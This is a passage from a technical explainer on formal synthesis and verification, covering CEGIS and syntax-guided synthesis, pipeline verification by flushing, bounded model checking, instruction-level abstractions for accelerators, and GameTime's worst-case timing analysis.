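Seshia shows two programs that this method deobfuscated in less than half a second each. One hid a multiplication by 45 in a loop controlled by three flags. The solver's four-line version multiplies the input y by 4 and adds y to get 5y, then multiplies 5y by 8 and adds 5y to get 45y. The other program swapped two network addresses through nested conditions, and the solver's version does the same with three XOR operations. The number of inputs the method needs depends on what the hidden program computes and on the library, so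 extra layers of obfuscation don't increase it. Neither result contains a loop, because the library can't express one. More recent work, such as *Control Flow Deobfuscation using Trace Informed Compositional Program Synthesis* (2024), uses synthesis against a broad class of obfuscations that rearrange a program's branches and loops.

### Structure hypotheses

The method of distinguishing inputs never checks its answer against a full specification. It relies on the library containing the right program, an assumption that can fail without warning.

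Suppose the black box clears the whole rightmost run of ones, while the library still contains only "subtract 1" and AND. No program from this library is correct. But the loop can run exactly as before, since 0001 and 0100 each contain a single 1, and it ends with x AND (x − 1). On 0110, this program gives 0100 where the black box gives 0000. The user gets this wrong program only because of the inputs the solver happened to pick. If it had picked 0110 in the second step, no program would have fitted the examples, and the method would have reported failure.

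The library is an example of a structure hypothesis. Seshia calls such a hypothesis *valid* if, whenever anything at all satisfies the specification, something of the assumed form does too. If C is the set of all candidates and H the set of those with the assumed form, this means

(some c in C satisfies Φ) implies (some c in H satisfies Φ).

Seshia then requires a method to be *conditionally sound*, meaning that every answer it gives is correct if the hypothesis is valid. One still has to prove this, but the proof can assume that the hypothesis is valid. Without such a proof, the method is a heuristic, though perhaps a very useful one.

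The assumption makes the search smaller and gives the learner a basis for generalizing beyond the examples. Without it, the learner could return a table that stores the examples and outputs 0 for every other input, which fits all the examples but is almost certainly wrong.

A false hypothesis does less damage in CEGIS because the verifier checks every candidate against Φ itself. The loop may report that no program of the assumed form exists, or keep searching, but it can't return a wrong program. Proofs by inductive invariant work the same way. Tools for checking circuits guess invariants of a few simple forms, discard those that fail in simulation and use a SAT solver to prove the rest. If the invariant needed has another form, the tool fails to prove the property, but it never accepts a faulty circuit.

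In other applications, the guarantee depends on the hypothesis. Seshia's method for predicting the running time of embedded software assumes a certain model of the processor's delays. The method for controllers that switch between modes assumes that the switching conditions are box-shaped, an assumption that can be justified for some systems.

### Sketching and syntax-guided synthesis

In sketching, the programmer writes the structure hypothesis as code. The 4-bit example could be written as the sketch `return x & ??`, where `??` is a hole for a constant, with the reference program `return x % 8` as the specification. The project page *Program Synthesis*, from a group that worked on sketching and related methods, lists programs the group has synthesized, including block ciphers (2006), optimized matrix code (2007), lock-free lists (2008) and dynamic-programming algorithms (2011).

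Syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS), which dates from 2013, is a standard way to state such problems. The input is a logical formula containing an unknown function f, plus a grammar that specifies which expressions may define f. A solution is an expression from the grammar that makes the formula valid when it replaces f. CEGIS is a way to solve SyGuS problems.

Seshia's lectures use the maximum of two integers. The specification is

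f(x, y) ≥ x and f(x, y) ≥ y and (f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y).

If the grammar allows only x, y, constants, addition and subtraction, every candidate has the form ax + by + k. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) require k = 0, a = 1 and b = 1. This leaves only x + y, which fails on (1, 1), so these four examples prove that the grammar contains no solution.

With "if … then … else" in the grammar, the lectures show this run:

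| Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) |
|---|---|
| x | (0, 1) |
| y | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0) |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none |

The third candidate, the constant 1, fits both examples but clearly does not compute a maximum. The learner can propose such candidates because the verifier will reject them.

SyGuS solvers differ mainly in how they find the next candidate. Enumerative solvers try expressions from the simplest upward and skip those that can't help. Symbolic solvers encode the choice of expression as an SMT query, as Brahma does. Stochastic solvers change expressions at random and tend to keep the changes that improve the fit. Seshia warns that small changes to the grammar can also affect the running time unpredictably. Ding and Qiu's *Enhanced Enumeration Techniques for Syntax-Guided Synthesis of Bit-Vector Manipulations* combines enumeration with a language model's suggestions about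 which components to try first.

### Other questions a learner can ask

The learner in CEGIS queries its oracle, the verifier, for an error in the current candidate, while a learner that uses distinguishing inputs makes a different kind of query. Jha and Seshia place both methods in one family, oracle-guided inductive synthesis (OGIS). Each method in the family has a learner, an oracle and an interface that fixes which queries the learner may make. The learner gets information about the specification only through the oracle's answers.

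The table lists their query types, using the 4-bit mask as the example. The correct mask is 7, and a pair such as (12, 4) means that input 12 gives output 4.

| Query | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is (9, 1) a correct pair? | Yes |
| Positive witness | Give a correct pair. | (12, 4) |
| Negative witness | Give an incorrect pair. | (12, 12) |
| Counterexample | Is there an error in c = 15? | (8, 8), or "none found" |
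| Correctness | Is c = 15 correct? | No, because of (8, 8) |
| Crafted correctness | Does c = 15 leave every x below 8 unchanged? | Yes |
| Distinguishing input | Does any mask besides c = 15 fit (7, 7)? | Yes, c = 7, which differs on input 8 |

The guarantee of correctness depends on whether the oracle answers correctness queries or counterexample queries. An oracle for correctness queries must find an error if there is one, so a "yes" from it is a proof. An oracle for counterexample queries may miss an error. A simulator that tries many inputs can therefore answer counterexample queries, but a loop that uses one ends with a candidate that has passed tests without being proved correct.

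Known algorithms use different sets of queries. Dana Angluin's classic L* algorithm learns finite automata from membership and correctness queries. Basic CEGIS uses positive witnesses and counterexamples. The full form of the distinguishing-input method adds one correctness query when a single program remains. That query catches the failure described above, if a specification exists and is not too hard to verify.

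Learning an invariant requires one more type of query, the implication query. Take the system from the first section, in which x and y both become x + y at every step, and suppose the learner proposes the invariant "x ≤ 100 and y ≥ 1". The state (60, 60) satisfies it, but the next state, (120, 120), does not. The system never reaches either state, and both satisfy y ≥ 1, so the invariant may include both or neither. The oracle can therefore only return the pair, with the condition that an invariant that includes the first state must also include the second.

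Jha and Seshia see four differences between formal inductive synthesis and ordinary machine learning. Formal synthesis has exact specifications and oracles that one can design. It also searches general programs, restricting them mainly to keep the search manageable, whereas machine learning typically searches a specialized class, such as linear functions, decision trees or neural networks of a fixed shape. Finally, formal synthesis uses general-purpose solvers that were not designed for learning, whereas machine learning uses algorithms made for its class of functions. The comparison dates from 2015, and the difference in what the two fields search for has narrowed now that language models write general programs.

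### Synthesis with a black-box oracle

A SyGuS solver needs the whole specification as a formula before it starts. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) removes this restriction by allowing part of the specification to be an external program that the solver can run but not inspect.

One of their examples asks for three prime numbers whose product is 76. A recursive definition of "prime" is easy to write in SMT-LIB, but the solver CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, could not solve the resulting problem. With an external program that tests for primes, their own tool, Delphi, took less than a second. It works as follows:

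1. The solver treats isPrime as an uninterpreted function. It knows nothing about this function yet, so it might propose 1, 1 and 76 and assume that all three are prime.
2. Delphi runs the external program on these numbers and adds the answers to the formula as facts, such as "isPrime(1) is false".
3. The solver tries again. If it proposes 2, 2 and 19, the external program confirms all three and the problem is solved. If the facts collected so far make the formula unsatisfiable, no solution exists.

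Delphi synthesizes programs by using this procedure as the verifier in CEGIS. Other oracles can send constraints directly to the learner. In one set of tests, Delphi had to find a formula that turns one picture into another, pixel by pixel. The oracle translates each candidate into C, compiles it, runs it on the first picture and compares the result with the second. If they differ, it returns the correct values for some of the wrong pixels. The learner therefore works with a few informative pixels instead of up to 65,536.

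With a limit of ten minutes per problem, Delphi solved 9 of 10 picture problems, while CVC4 solved none from an equivalent description without oracles. On 112 problems that required a controller to keep a system stable, Delphi solved 104 and CVC4 solved 16. The oracle for these problems used a numerical library, so the solver avoided some difficult nonlinear arithmetic. When the controller also had to keep the system within safe limits for a given time, Delphi solved 31 of 112 problems and CVC4 solved none. Oracles don't help when the specification is already simple. On 150 tasks specified only by input-output examples, CVC4 solved all of them and Delphi solved 148.

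Polgreen and colleagues prove that any program their algorithm returns is a valid solution. The proof assumes the oracle's answers are true, so an error in the numerical library would carry over into the result. The oracle must also always return the same answer for the same input.

The satisfiability procedure always finishes if the theory is decidable and the oracle has finitely many possible inputs. If the inputs are integers, it may run forever. For example, when searching for an even prime greater than 2, the solver has no information about primes except the oracle's answers, so it can try 4, 6, 8 and so on without end.

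### When does the loop end?

If the class of candidates is finite and each solver call terminates, CEGIS terminates. Each counterexample rules out at least the candidate it refutes, so there can't be more rounds than candidates.

For an infinite class of programs, the answer depends on the oracle. If the verifier can always decide whether a candidate is fully correct, a learner that tries the simplest candidates first will reach a correct one if it exists, but may search forever if none does. Jha and Seshia study a harder case, in which the target is a set of natural numbers representing the behaviors a program may have, and the verifier detects only numbers that the candidate wrongly includes. A candidate that merely omits some members of the target passes this check, so the learner also receives a stream of positive examples that eventually contains every member. The learner succeeds if,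 from some point on, it always proposes the right set, though Jha and Seshia point out that it doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

They compare four kinds of verifier by which families of sets a learner can identify with each. The table gives their results relative to a verifier that may return any counterexample.

| Counterexamples the verifier returns | Learner with unlimited memory | Learner with finite memory |
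|---|---|---|
| The smallest one | equal | equal |
| Only those below a fixed constant | weaker | weaker |
| Only those smaller than some positive example so far | weaker | neither weaker nor stronger |

The last two rows correspond to common practice. Engineers often check a system only for runs up to a fixed length, or look for bugs by changing a run they know is correct.

Small counterexamples don't make anything learnable that wasn't already learnable (first row), because a learner that receives a large counterexample can find the smallest one itself by asking the verifier about one number at a time. This takes extra queries, so small counterexamples may still save time.

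Jha and Seshia use the sets {n ≤ i}, one for each i, to show what the third kind of verifier misses. Suppose the target is {n ≤ 5}. With an ordinary verifier, the learner can propose {n ≤ 0}, {n ≤ 1} and so on. The first six candidates pass, the verifier rejects {n ≤ 6} with the counterexample 6, and the learner returns to {n ≤ 5}. The third kind of verifier can only give counterexamples smaller than some positive example. Here it never gives any, because every number outside the target is above 5 and every positive example is at most 5.

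Jha and Seshia conclude that a learner can't identify this family with such a verifier, but their argument ignores the information in the positive examples. A learner that always proposes the largest number it has seen as the limit will arrive at 5 without any counterexamples. The argument works if one adds the set of all natural numbers to the family and allows examples to repeat. Then no learner is guaranteed to determine from positive examples alone whether the set is finite. With an ordinary verifier, the learner can find out immediately by proposing the set of all natural numbers, since it will get a counterexample unless that is right. The restricted verifier still returns no counterexample, and neither does one with a fixed bound if i is at least as large as the bound.

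The restricted verifier can also have an advantage when the learner has finite memory. The learner forgets old examples, but it can use test queries to recover what it has forgotten, because this verifier's answers depend on the largest positive example so far. Jha and Seshia construct a family for which they argue that this recovery is necessary. The result depends on a strict definition of finite memory, since a learner that could store one number, the largest positive example so far, could run the same tests with an ordinary verifier.

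For finite classes, the open question is how many examples the loop needs. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns introduced a measure for this, the *teaching dimension* of a class, which is the number of examples a perfectly helpful teacher needs to identify the target that is hardest to teach. For the 4-bit masks it is 1, because 15 AND c equals c, so the correct output for the input 15 is the mask itself. A verifier that returned 15 as its first counterexample would have ended the search immediately. Another verifier could have returned 1, 2, 4 and 8 in turn, revealing one bit each time.

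Jha and Seshia prove that minimizing the number of queries is NP-hard, even for finite classes. Each example rules out some of the wrong candidates, and the task is to rule out all of them with as few examples as possible. This is the minimum set cover problem, for which no fast algorithm is known.

They also give the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of examples that any such loop needs. The proof assumes that the examples alone identify the correct program, as they do in the distinguishing-input method. A loop with a verifier can sometimes need far fewer. One example is the class of programs that read a 32-bit word and return 0, except that they may return 1 on a single input. To teach the program that always returns 0, a teacher has to show all 2³² inputs, because any input left out could be the exception. The teaching dimension of this class is therefore one less than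 the number of programs in it, which is the highest value possible. In CEGIS, the learner can propose "always 0" first. If that is correct, the verifier proves it and the learner needs no examples. If it is wrong, the counterexample is the exceptional input, and the next candidate is correct.

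## How are the tools used to design and verify hardware?

Chip designers adopted automated proof early, partly because bugs found late are expensive. In *Automatic Verification of Pipelined Microprocessor Control*, Burch and Dill (1994) cite an estimate that each extra month of design time for the MIPS 4000 processor cost $3 million to $8 million, and that verification and testing took 27% of the design time. Processors also have a fairly complete specification, which most software lacks. The instruction set describes what each instruction does to the registers and memory, as if the processor executed one instruction at a time.

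### Flushing the pipeline

A pipelined processor starts an instruction before earlier ones have finished, so its registers may never match those in the instruction-set description. Burch and Dill solve this by letting the pipeline finish its work before comparing the two. Almost every processor has a stall input, which keeps new instructions out while those already inside continue. Stalling for enough cycles empties, or flushes, the pipeline.

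The verifier takes an arbitrary pipeline state and an arbitrary next instruction, and computes the outcome in two ways:

1. It flushes the pipeline, keeps only what a programmer can see (registers, memory and program counter), and executes the new instruction as the instruction set prescribes.
2. It lets the new instruction enter the pipeline for one cycle, then flushes the pipeline and keeps what a programmer can see.

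The processor is correct if the two outcomes are always equal. A single comparison covers programs of any length, because it starts from an arbitrary state.

Burch and Dill's smallest example is a pipeline with three stages, which read two registers, compute a result and write it back. Suppose the instruction in the middle stage is computing a value v for register d, and let R be the register file with all earlier results in it. The next instruction needs the contents of registers s₁ and s₂.

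In the first computation, v is already in register d when the new instruction reads s₁. In the second, v has not arrived yet, so the pipeline needs forwarding logic. If s₁ = d, the new instruction takes v directly, and otherwise it reads s₁ from R. The solver checks both cases. If s₁ = d, both computations give v. If s₁ ≠ d, writing v to d does not change s₁, so both give its old content. The same argument works for s₂, so the arithmetic unit receives equal inputs in both computations. The verifier treats that unit as an uninterpreted function, so equal inputs give equal results, which completes the proof. If the designer had omitted the forwarding logic, the solver would return a counterexample with s₁ = d.

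The proof does not specify the width of a register, the number of registers or the operations available, so it holds for any choice of these. It took 0.37 seconds on a workstation of the time. The running time of an earlier automatic method grew roughly with the square of the width and the cube of the number of registers. However, the proof assumes that the arithmetic unit is correct, which needs a separate check.

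The same method verified a five-stage version of DLX, a textbook processor, in under 66 seconds. When Burch and Dill planted a bug in its forwarding logic, the verifier produced counterexamples in about eight seconds. This pipeline sometimes has to skip a cycle, and the instruction-set model must then wait. A processor that stopped executing instructions would still match the waiting model, so the verifier also checks that the pipeline makes progress. Burch and Dill did not model interrupts or memory systems, which they call a rich source of bugs.

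Their logic contains no arithmetic. UCLID, a verifier that Randal Bryant, Shuvendu Lahiri and Sanjit Seshia built in the early 2000s, added counters and lambda expressions. With counters, a formula can add 1, subtract 1 and compare values with <, which is enough to describe the two ends of a queue. A lambda expression defines a function by a rule. For example, memory after a write of v to address a is the function that returns v for address a and the old content for every other address. The logic remains decidable, and UCLID translates each formula into SAT, the eager approach described earlier. Its developers applied it to a unit that executes instructions out of order and to the load-store unit of an industrial microprocessor. Other researchers used it on eight pipeline models resembling Intel's XScale processor, with features such as interrupts and branch prediction. Proving that these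 models also make progress added only 4.3% to the verification time.

Flushing produces an impractically large number of cases for deep pipelines that start several instructions per cycle. Burch later had to split the proof for one such pipeline into three parts and add control inputs to the design by hand.

### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Not every circuit has an instruction set to compare it with. Often the engineer has a single property P that should hold in every reachable state. Bounded model checking looks for a violation after exactly k steps by writing out k copies of the circuit's step relation T in one formula:

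I(x₀) and T(x₀, x₁) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and not P(xₖ).

Here the predicate I describes the initial states, and each xᵢ stands for the values of all the circuit's registers after i steps. Any solution is a run that ends in a violation. The tool tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a solution or runs out of time.

Suppose a 4-bit counter c starts at 0, counts up to 9 and returns to 0, and the property to check is c ≠ 12. The formula for a violation within k steps is unsatisfiable for every k. At k = 9 this is a full proof, because the counter has visited every value it can reach. For most designs, the k needed to cover every reachable state is unknown or too large to check, so an unsatisfiable result proves the property only for the first k steps. If a fault appears only when a 32-bit counter overflows, for example, a bounded check has to unroll about four billion steps to find it.

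Bounded checks are still popular because they find bugs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)*, mention the usual explanation, the "small world hypothesis" that a short sequence of steps is likely to reach any accidental bug. They add that the hypothesis does not cover flaws planted on purpose.

K-induction can extend a bounded check to runs of any length. Ordinary induction fails for the counter because c = 11 satisfies the property and the next value is 12. The counter never reaches 11, but the induction step does not exclude unreachable states. K-induction assumes the property for several consecutive states instead of one. In Barrett and colleagues' formulation, the solver must show that no violation occurs within the first k steps, and that no k + 1 consecutive states satisfying P can lead to a state that violates it. The counter can reach 12 only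 from 10 through 11, and no value leads to 10, since 9 goes back to 0. With k = 2, a counterexample would need three consecutive states before 12. Only two exist, so the proof succeeds.

If the counter also has a pause input, it can stay at 11 for any number of steps before moving to 12, so k-induction fails for every k. The proof works again if all the states in the sequence must be different. With this requirement, k-induction is complete for circuits, because they have finitely many states, but the k it needs may be too large to be practical. The inductive invariant c ≤ 9 would prove the property for both versions immediately, if the tool could find it.

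### Finding the missing condition

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement finds conditions on a system's state by starting with a model that is too coarse. In the variant that Barrett and colleagues describe, the tool keeps only the truth values of a few conditions. It allows a step between two abstract states whenever a real step connects states that they represent, so the abstract model includes every run of the real system and usually some extra ones.

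Suppose the tool starts with the single condition c = 12. The abstract model then has two states, and a step leads from "not 12" to "12" because 11 goes to 12. The tool translates this abstract run back into a formula about the real counter. The formula requires the counter to start at 0 and be 12 one step later. A solution would be a real bug. The solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, so the counterexample is spurious and the tool refines the model, perhaps by adding the condition c ≤ 9. This condition is true at the start, and no step makes it false. The abstract model can no longer reach 12, so the real counter can't either. For circuits, tools often leave out gates instead and restore those that turn out to matter.

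Simulation can also suggest invariants. Typical guesses are that two signals are always equal or that a bit is always 0. Some of these patterns hold only in the simulated runs. If an 8-bit counter runs for 100 steps from 0, its top bit stays 0, but the solver refutes the guess that it always will by finding the step from 127 to 128. The tool assumes all the guesses at once, uses the solver to find which still hold after one step, discards the others and repeats. When no more guesses fail, the remaining ones form an inductive invariant, provided they all hold in the initial state. The tool may discard a true guess because it fails after a step from an unreachable state, and the proof may then fail without it.

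Signals that are always equal are especially useful because the tool can merge them and work on a smaller circuit. This technique, called sweeping, used to work on single bits. *SMT-Sweep* (2025) extends it to machine words and arrays, and is on average about 44 times faster than bit-level sweeping and 69 times faster than giving an SMT solver the whole problem at once.

### Synthesizing an instruction set for an accelerator

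A modern chip also contains accelerators, which are circuits for one job such as encryption or image processing. Apple's A10 has 40 of them, according to Huang and colleagues. An accelerator has no instruction set, so the flushing method has no specification to compare it with, and anyone checking the firmware that controls it lacks a precise description of what the commands do. Sharad Malik's group at Princeton proposed treating each command as an instruction. For an encryption accelerator, "write 1 to address FF00" becomes the instruction "start encryption". The resulting description is called an instruction-level abstraction, and it specifies only how each command changes the state that firmware can see.

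Writing such a description by hand is tedious, and the accelerator often exists already. In *Template-based Synthesis of Instruction-Level Abstractions for SoC Verification*, Subramanyan, Vizel and colleagues showed how to synthesize the description. An engineer writes a template that leaves some choices open, and the tool makes those choices by running a simulator of the hardware. They and their successors call the algorithm CEGIS, but it uses the distinguishing inputs described in the previous section, with the simulator as the black box.

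Subramanyan, Huang and colleagues, in *Template-based Parameterized Synthesis of Uniform Instruction-Level Abstractions for SoC Verification*, illustrate this with a processor that has four registers and can only add and subtract. For the register R0, the template leaves four choices open:

- The first operand is the content of any of the registers R0 to R3.
- The second operand is also the content of a register, or else a constant stored next to the instruction.
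- The result is either the sum or the difference of the operands.
- R0 either receives this result or keeps its old value.

The tool has to settle these choices for each of the 256 instruction codes. For code 0, the solver first proposes an input with R0 = R1 = 0, R2 = 71 and R3 = 1, and the simulator returns 0 as the new R0. The second input has R0 = 71, R1 = 15 and zeros elsewhere, and the simulator returns 142. Only R0 + R0 fits both results. For code 1, the tool can reuse both inputs, changing only the instruction code. The second result is now 71, so the instruction could either add the constant or leave R0 unchanged. A third input with a nonzero constant shows that it leaves R0 unchanged. Reusing inputs made synthesis up to 18 times faster, but typically only about twice as fast.

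The main test was a small system with an 8051 microcontroller and two accelerators, one for AES encryption and one for the hash function SHA-1. The template for the 8051 was about 500 lines long, compared with 3,000 for the simulator and 9,600 for the hardware description. The first version of the tool took a few seconds per instruction for most parts of the state, but for the internal memory it took about 20 minutes on average and nearly four hours at worst.

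The result is correct only if the template can express the right behavior and the simulator has no bugs. A model checker therefore compares the synthesized description with the hardware design. The process uncovered 15 bugs, seven in the simulator and eight in the hardware design. One of the eight was a class of forwarding errors that affected 17 instructions. The template also had one error, in the instruction POP, which loads a value from the stack into a register and then lowers the stack pointer. The order of these steps matters when the register is the stack pointer itself, and the template and the hardware used opposite orders.

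For the 239 instructions without the forwarding error, the model checker tried to prove that the design and the description agree on five parts of the state:

| Part of the state | Instructions proved for runs of any length | Bounded check only | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program counter | 96 | 143 | 0 |
| Accumulator | 56 | 182 | 1 |
| Internal memory | 1 | 238 | 0 |
| External memory, data sent | 238 | 1 | 0 |
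| External memory, address sent | 239 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the bounded checks covered more than 30 cycles, while an attempt to check all the instructions in one model had reached only 17 cycles after five hours. These results are for a simplified system in which Subramanyan and colleagues cut the internal memory from 256 bytes to 16 and treated encryption and hashing as uninterpreted functions.

### The cost of checking and of synthesizing

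These results seem to contradict the rule that synthesis is harder than verification. For circuits without memory, checking equivalence is in NP because a single input with different outputs proves a difference. Synthesis from a finite set of components has the extra layer described earlier, and Seshia classifies it as Σ₂-complete, where the 2 stands for the two layers.

In the 8051 project, synthesis finished, but most of the proofs about the processor's internal state did not. The template limited the choices for each instruction, and the simulator gave the output for one input at a time, so no synthesis query needed two layers of quantifiers. The proofs had to cover runs of any length on a circuit with memory. That problem is PSPACE-complete, and theorists believe it is harder than solving queries with one or two layers of quantifiers.

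### Larger designs and industrial use

Huang and colleagues applied instruction-level abstractions to bigger designs, using Z3 and commercial tools. They proved in about 15 minutes that two descriptions of the AES accelerator, one synthesized from C code and one from the hardware design, are equivalent. Full proofs for an image-blurring accelerator and for one that runs a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple kind of neural network, took two to 16 hours each. They again left the functions that do the numerical work, such as the blurring itself, uninterpreted.

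Their largest design was Rocket, an open-source RISC-V processor, whose comparison model had about 320,000 gates. The first induction attempts failed on unreachable states. The team studied these by hand to find the invariants they needed, for example that a forwarded value always equals the value the earlier instruction finally writes. They proved the invariants and the interrupt handling completely, but for ordinary instructions they got only a bounded check of 40 cycles, after 86 hours. The check started from any state that satisfies the invariants, not just from power-on, which makes the bound less restrictive. It still does not cover instructions that take unusually long, for instance while waiting for memory. The check also exposed a bug in which the instructions that return from a trap set certain status bits to 0 instead of 1. Rocket's developers have since fixed it.

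The same project shows that a simulator can follow the specification and still hide a software bug. An early RISC-V version of the operating system seL4 lacked an instruction that clears outdated address translations. It ran correctly on the standard simulator, which clears them more often than the specification requires. When Huang and colleagues removed the extra clearing, the system crashed.

In 2012, Seshia described model checking and theorem proving as routine in integrated circuit design, but companies publish few details. *Specification and Modeling for Systems-on-Chip Security Verification* documents one case, in which Malik and Subramanyan examined firmware for a commercial phone and tablet chip before its release to see whether untrusted software could obtain a secret key. Their tool follows two copies of the program at once and uses the solver to check whether different values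 of the secret can lead to different values in a place the attacker can read. Within 30 minutes per run, it explored every path in four of the six message handlers they examined. It found a bug that could expose the key and that simulation and manual code review had both missed.

The hardware model-checking competition, which has had 13 editions since 2007, gives a broader picture of what current tools can do. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, report these winning results, with a limit of one hour on 16 processor cores per problem:

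| Type of problem | Winner | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, single bits | rIC3 | 274 of 330 |
| Safety, machine words | rIC3 | 267 of 330 |
| Safety, words and arrays | Pono | 165 of 310 |
| Liveness (something must keep happening), single bits | nuXmv | 220 of 264 |

The organizers had removed problems that every entrant solved within ten seconds, so the success rate on everyday problems is probably higher. The first two rows use the same 330 designs, and describing them at the word level instead of the bit level gave the winner no advantage. Problems with arrays are clearly harder. Together, the entrants left unsolved 171 of the 640 word-level problems, which include those with arrays, and 86 of the 594 bit-level ones.

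On bit-level safety problems, a tool's claim that a property holds counts only if the tool supplies a certificate. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2024) explain that the certificate is itself a circuit, which must simulate the original and have an inductive property. A SAT solver can check both conditions without repeating the search. In 2025 the checker rejected 9 of the 992 bit-level certificates. Checking all the bit-level answers took 33 hours, while finding them took 900 hours.

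## How are the tools used for embedded software and control systems?

Embedded software runs inside a machine such as a car or a drone, and its specification covers more than the values it computes. A flight controller has to respond before a deadline and stay within an energy limit, and the aircraft it steers moves continuously, according to differential equations. The environment is usually the hard part to model. For example, running time depends on caches and pipelines whose details the chip maker may not publish. The methods below mostly replace a hand-built model of the environment with measurements or simulations, so they are easier to apply but prove less.

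### Predicting the longest running time

To schedule the tasks on a processor, an engineer needs each task's worst-case execution time. Conventional tools compute an upper bound from a hand-built model of the processor. If the bound exceeds the deadline, the engineer can't tell whether the task can actually miss it or the bound is just loose, and the tool supplies no input that would show which.

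Measuring every path through the program is rarely possible, because 50 independent "if" statements in a row give 2⁵⁰ paths. Timing each statement separately doesn't work well either. In an example from Seshia, the last statement of a program reads a memory cell. The read is fast if the path taken has already brought that cell into the cache, but can take about ten times as long if it hasn't.

*Game-Theoretic Timing Analysis* (Seshia and Rakhlin, 2008) introduced GameTime, which measures how long a few program paths take on the real processor and predicts the times of the rest. GameTime unrolls all loops up to a known limit, so the program becomes a graph without cycles. Each path is then a list with one entry per edge of the graph, which is 1 if the path uses that edge and 0 if it doesn't. These lists can be added and subtracted, and a small *basis* of paths is enough to express all the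 others.

Take a program that raises a number to a power, as encryption software does. For each bit of the exponent it squares the base, and if the bit is 1 it also does a multiplication. A 2-bit exponent gives four paths, and

path(11) = path(10) + path(01) − path(00),

because every edge occurs equally often on both sides. If the exponents 00, 10 and 01 take 100, 130 and 128 cycles, the prediction for 11 is 130 + 128 − 100 = 158. With N such choices in a row there are 2ᴺ paths, but N + 1 of them form a basis.

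GameTime works as follows:

1. It picks a basis in which every path has coefficients between −2 and 2, so that errors in the measurements don't grow much in the predictions.
2. For each basis path, an SMT solver receives the conditions that hold along it. A solution is an input that drives the program down that path. If there is none, the path can never occur and GameTime looks for another.
3. It runs the program on these inputs and records only the total time of each run.
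4. From the totals it estimates a weight for every edge, computes the path with the largest total weight, and runs that path to get its actual time.

The structure hypothesis behind this is the *weight-plus-perturbation model*. The time of a path is the sum of its edge weights, which don't depend on the path, plus a path-dependent perturbation. The average perturbation on any path is at most μ_max. The perturbation includes cache effects like the one above, so μ_max is small on a processor with predictable timing.

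Seshia and Rakhlin treat the platform as an opponent in a game that can choose new weights in every round, based on all earlier runs. The opponent could exploit a fixed rule for picking paths, so GameTime picks a basis path at random. For that path, it records the measured time multiplied by b, the number of basis paths, and it records 0 for the others. With three basis paths, a path that takes 100 cycles is recorded as 300 in about a third of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to about 100.

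GameTime's guarantee holds only if one path is the longest in every round by a margin ρ greater than 4bμ_max, where b is the number of basis paths and μ_max bounds the average perturbation. With 18 basis paths and an average perturbation of up to 2 cycles, the margin must exceed 144 cycles. When the condition holds, GameTime finds the longest path with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of runs that is polynomial in b, μ_max, the path lengths and ln(1/δ). The number of runs in the theorem is far from practical. For six basis paths, times up to 350 cycles, perturbations of at most 20 cycles that average at most 1, a margin of 50 cycles and a probability of 99%, the formula gives about ten million runs.

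The experiments needed far fewer. Seshia and Rakhlin used a deterministic processor simulator and ran each basis path once. They compared GameTime with Chronos, a conventional tool, and with 500 random inputs per task. The times are in cycles:

| Task | Paths | Basis paths | Chronos bound | Longest random run | GameTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone altitude | 11 | 6 | 567 | 175 | 348 |
| Drone stabilization | 216 | 10 | 1,379 | 1,435 | 1,513 |
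| Drone climb control | 657 | 18 | 1,254 | 646 | 952 |
| Car window control | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 183 | 8,584 | 4,249 | 4,252 |

GameTime's figures come from actual runs, so the true worst case can't be lower. On the stabilization task, GameTime measured a longer time than Chronos's "upper bound", so that bound was wrong. Chronos's processor model had badly underestimated instruction cache misses. On the window control, Chronos erred in the other direction, assuming 106 mispredicted branches where the run had 19. Random testing did practically as well as GameTime on that task, but on the climb control it fell a third short of the worst time.

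GameTime can also predict execution times other than the longest. For the exponentiation program with an 8-bit exponent, Seshia reports that measuring nine paths gave the exact distribution of times over all 256. In *Timing Analysis of Interrupt-Driven Programs under Context Bounds* (2011), Kotker, Sadigh and Seshia extended the method to programs that sensors can interrupt. They use the minimum time between interrupts to limit how many can occur, then build a single program that contains every possible interleaving. For one robot program, they assumed at least 50 microseconds between interrupts. With one interrupt, the worst-case time was longer than 50 microseconds, so a second could arrive. With two, it was 87 microseconds, and a third could not arrive before 100, so they needed to consider only two. On an ARM board, the predictions were within 5% of the measured times, and mostly within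 2%. For the larger programs, though, they could check only 16 paths out of thousands.

GameTime can misidentify a program's slowest path, although Kotker and colleagues had earlier written that it always found the worst path in practice. In *On Systematic Testing for Execution-Time Analysis*, Bundala and Seshia (2015) tested it on an automotive task. The path it ranked slowest, predicted to take 13,595 cycles, took 8,106, while the path it ranked third took 11,515. GameTime also gave no usable error bound, because μ_max was unknown.

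Bundala and Seshia's own algorithm finds the smallest deviation D for which some set of edge weights fits all the measurements to within D. It then finds the longest path that any such weights allow. On the automotive task, this cuts the guaranteed error from 26 to 14 times μ_max using the same measurements, and measuring more paths reduces it further. The algorithm found a longer path than GameTime on three of six tasks, but only by 1, 10 and 45 cycles. On the largest task it took 55 minutes, compared with three and a half for GameTime. The error bounds it prints are estimates, because they use D in place of μ_max, which may be larger. Bundala and Seshia add that measuring energy instead of cycles could identify the input that drains the battery fastest.

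GameTime is still available, and icyphy's setup guide, *Gametime Project Setup on Linux and macOS*, describes a version that runs on ARM and x86 machines and on an emulator of FlexPRET, a processor designed for precise timing. In the guide's sample output, all six predictions are within one cycle of the measurements. Lohstroh, Castrillon and colleagues (2024) try to make timing easier to predict with a virtual machine that follows a precomputed schedule and has well-defined worst-case bounds. Proofs about timing and proofs about function remain separate. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on the software verifier of that name, notes that no current tool checks both together by encoding the timing model as SMT constraints.

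### Learning when to switch modes

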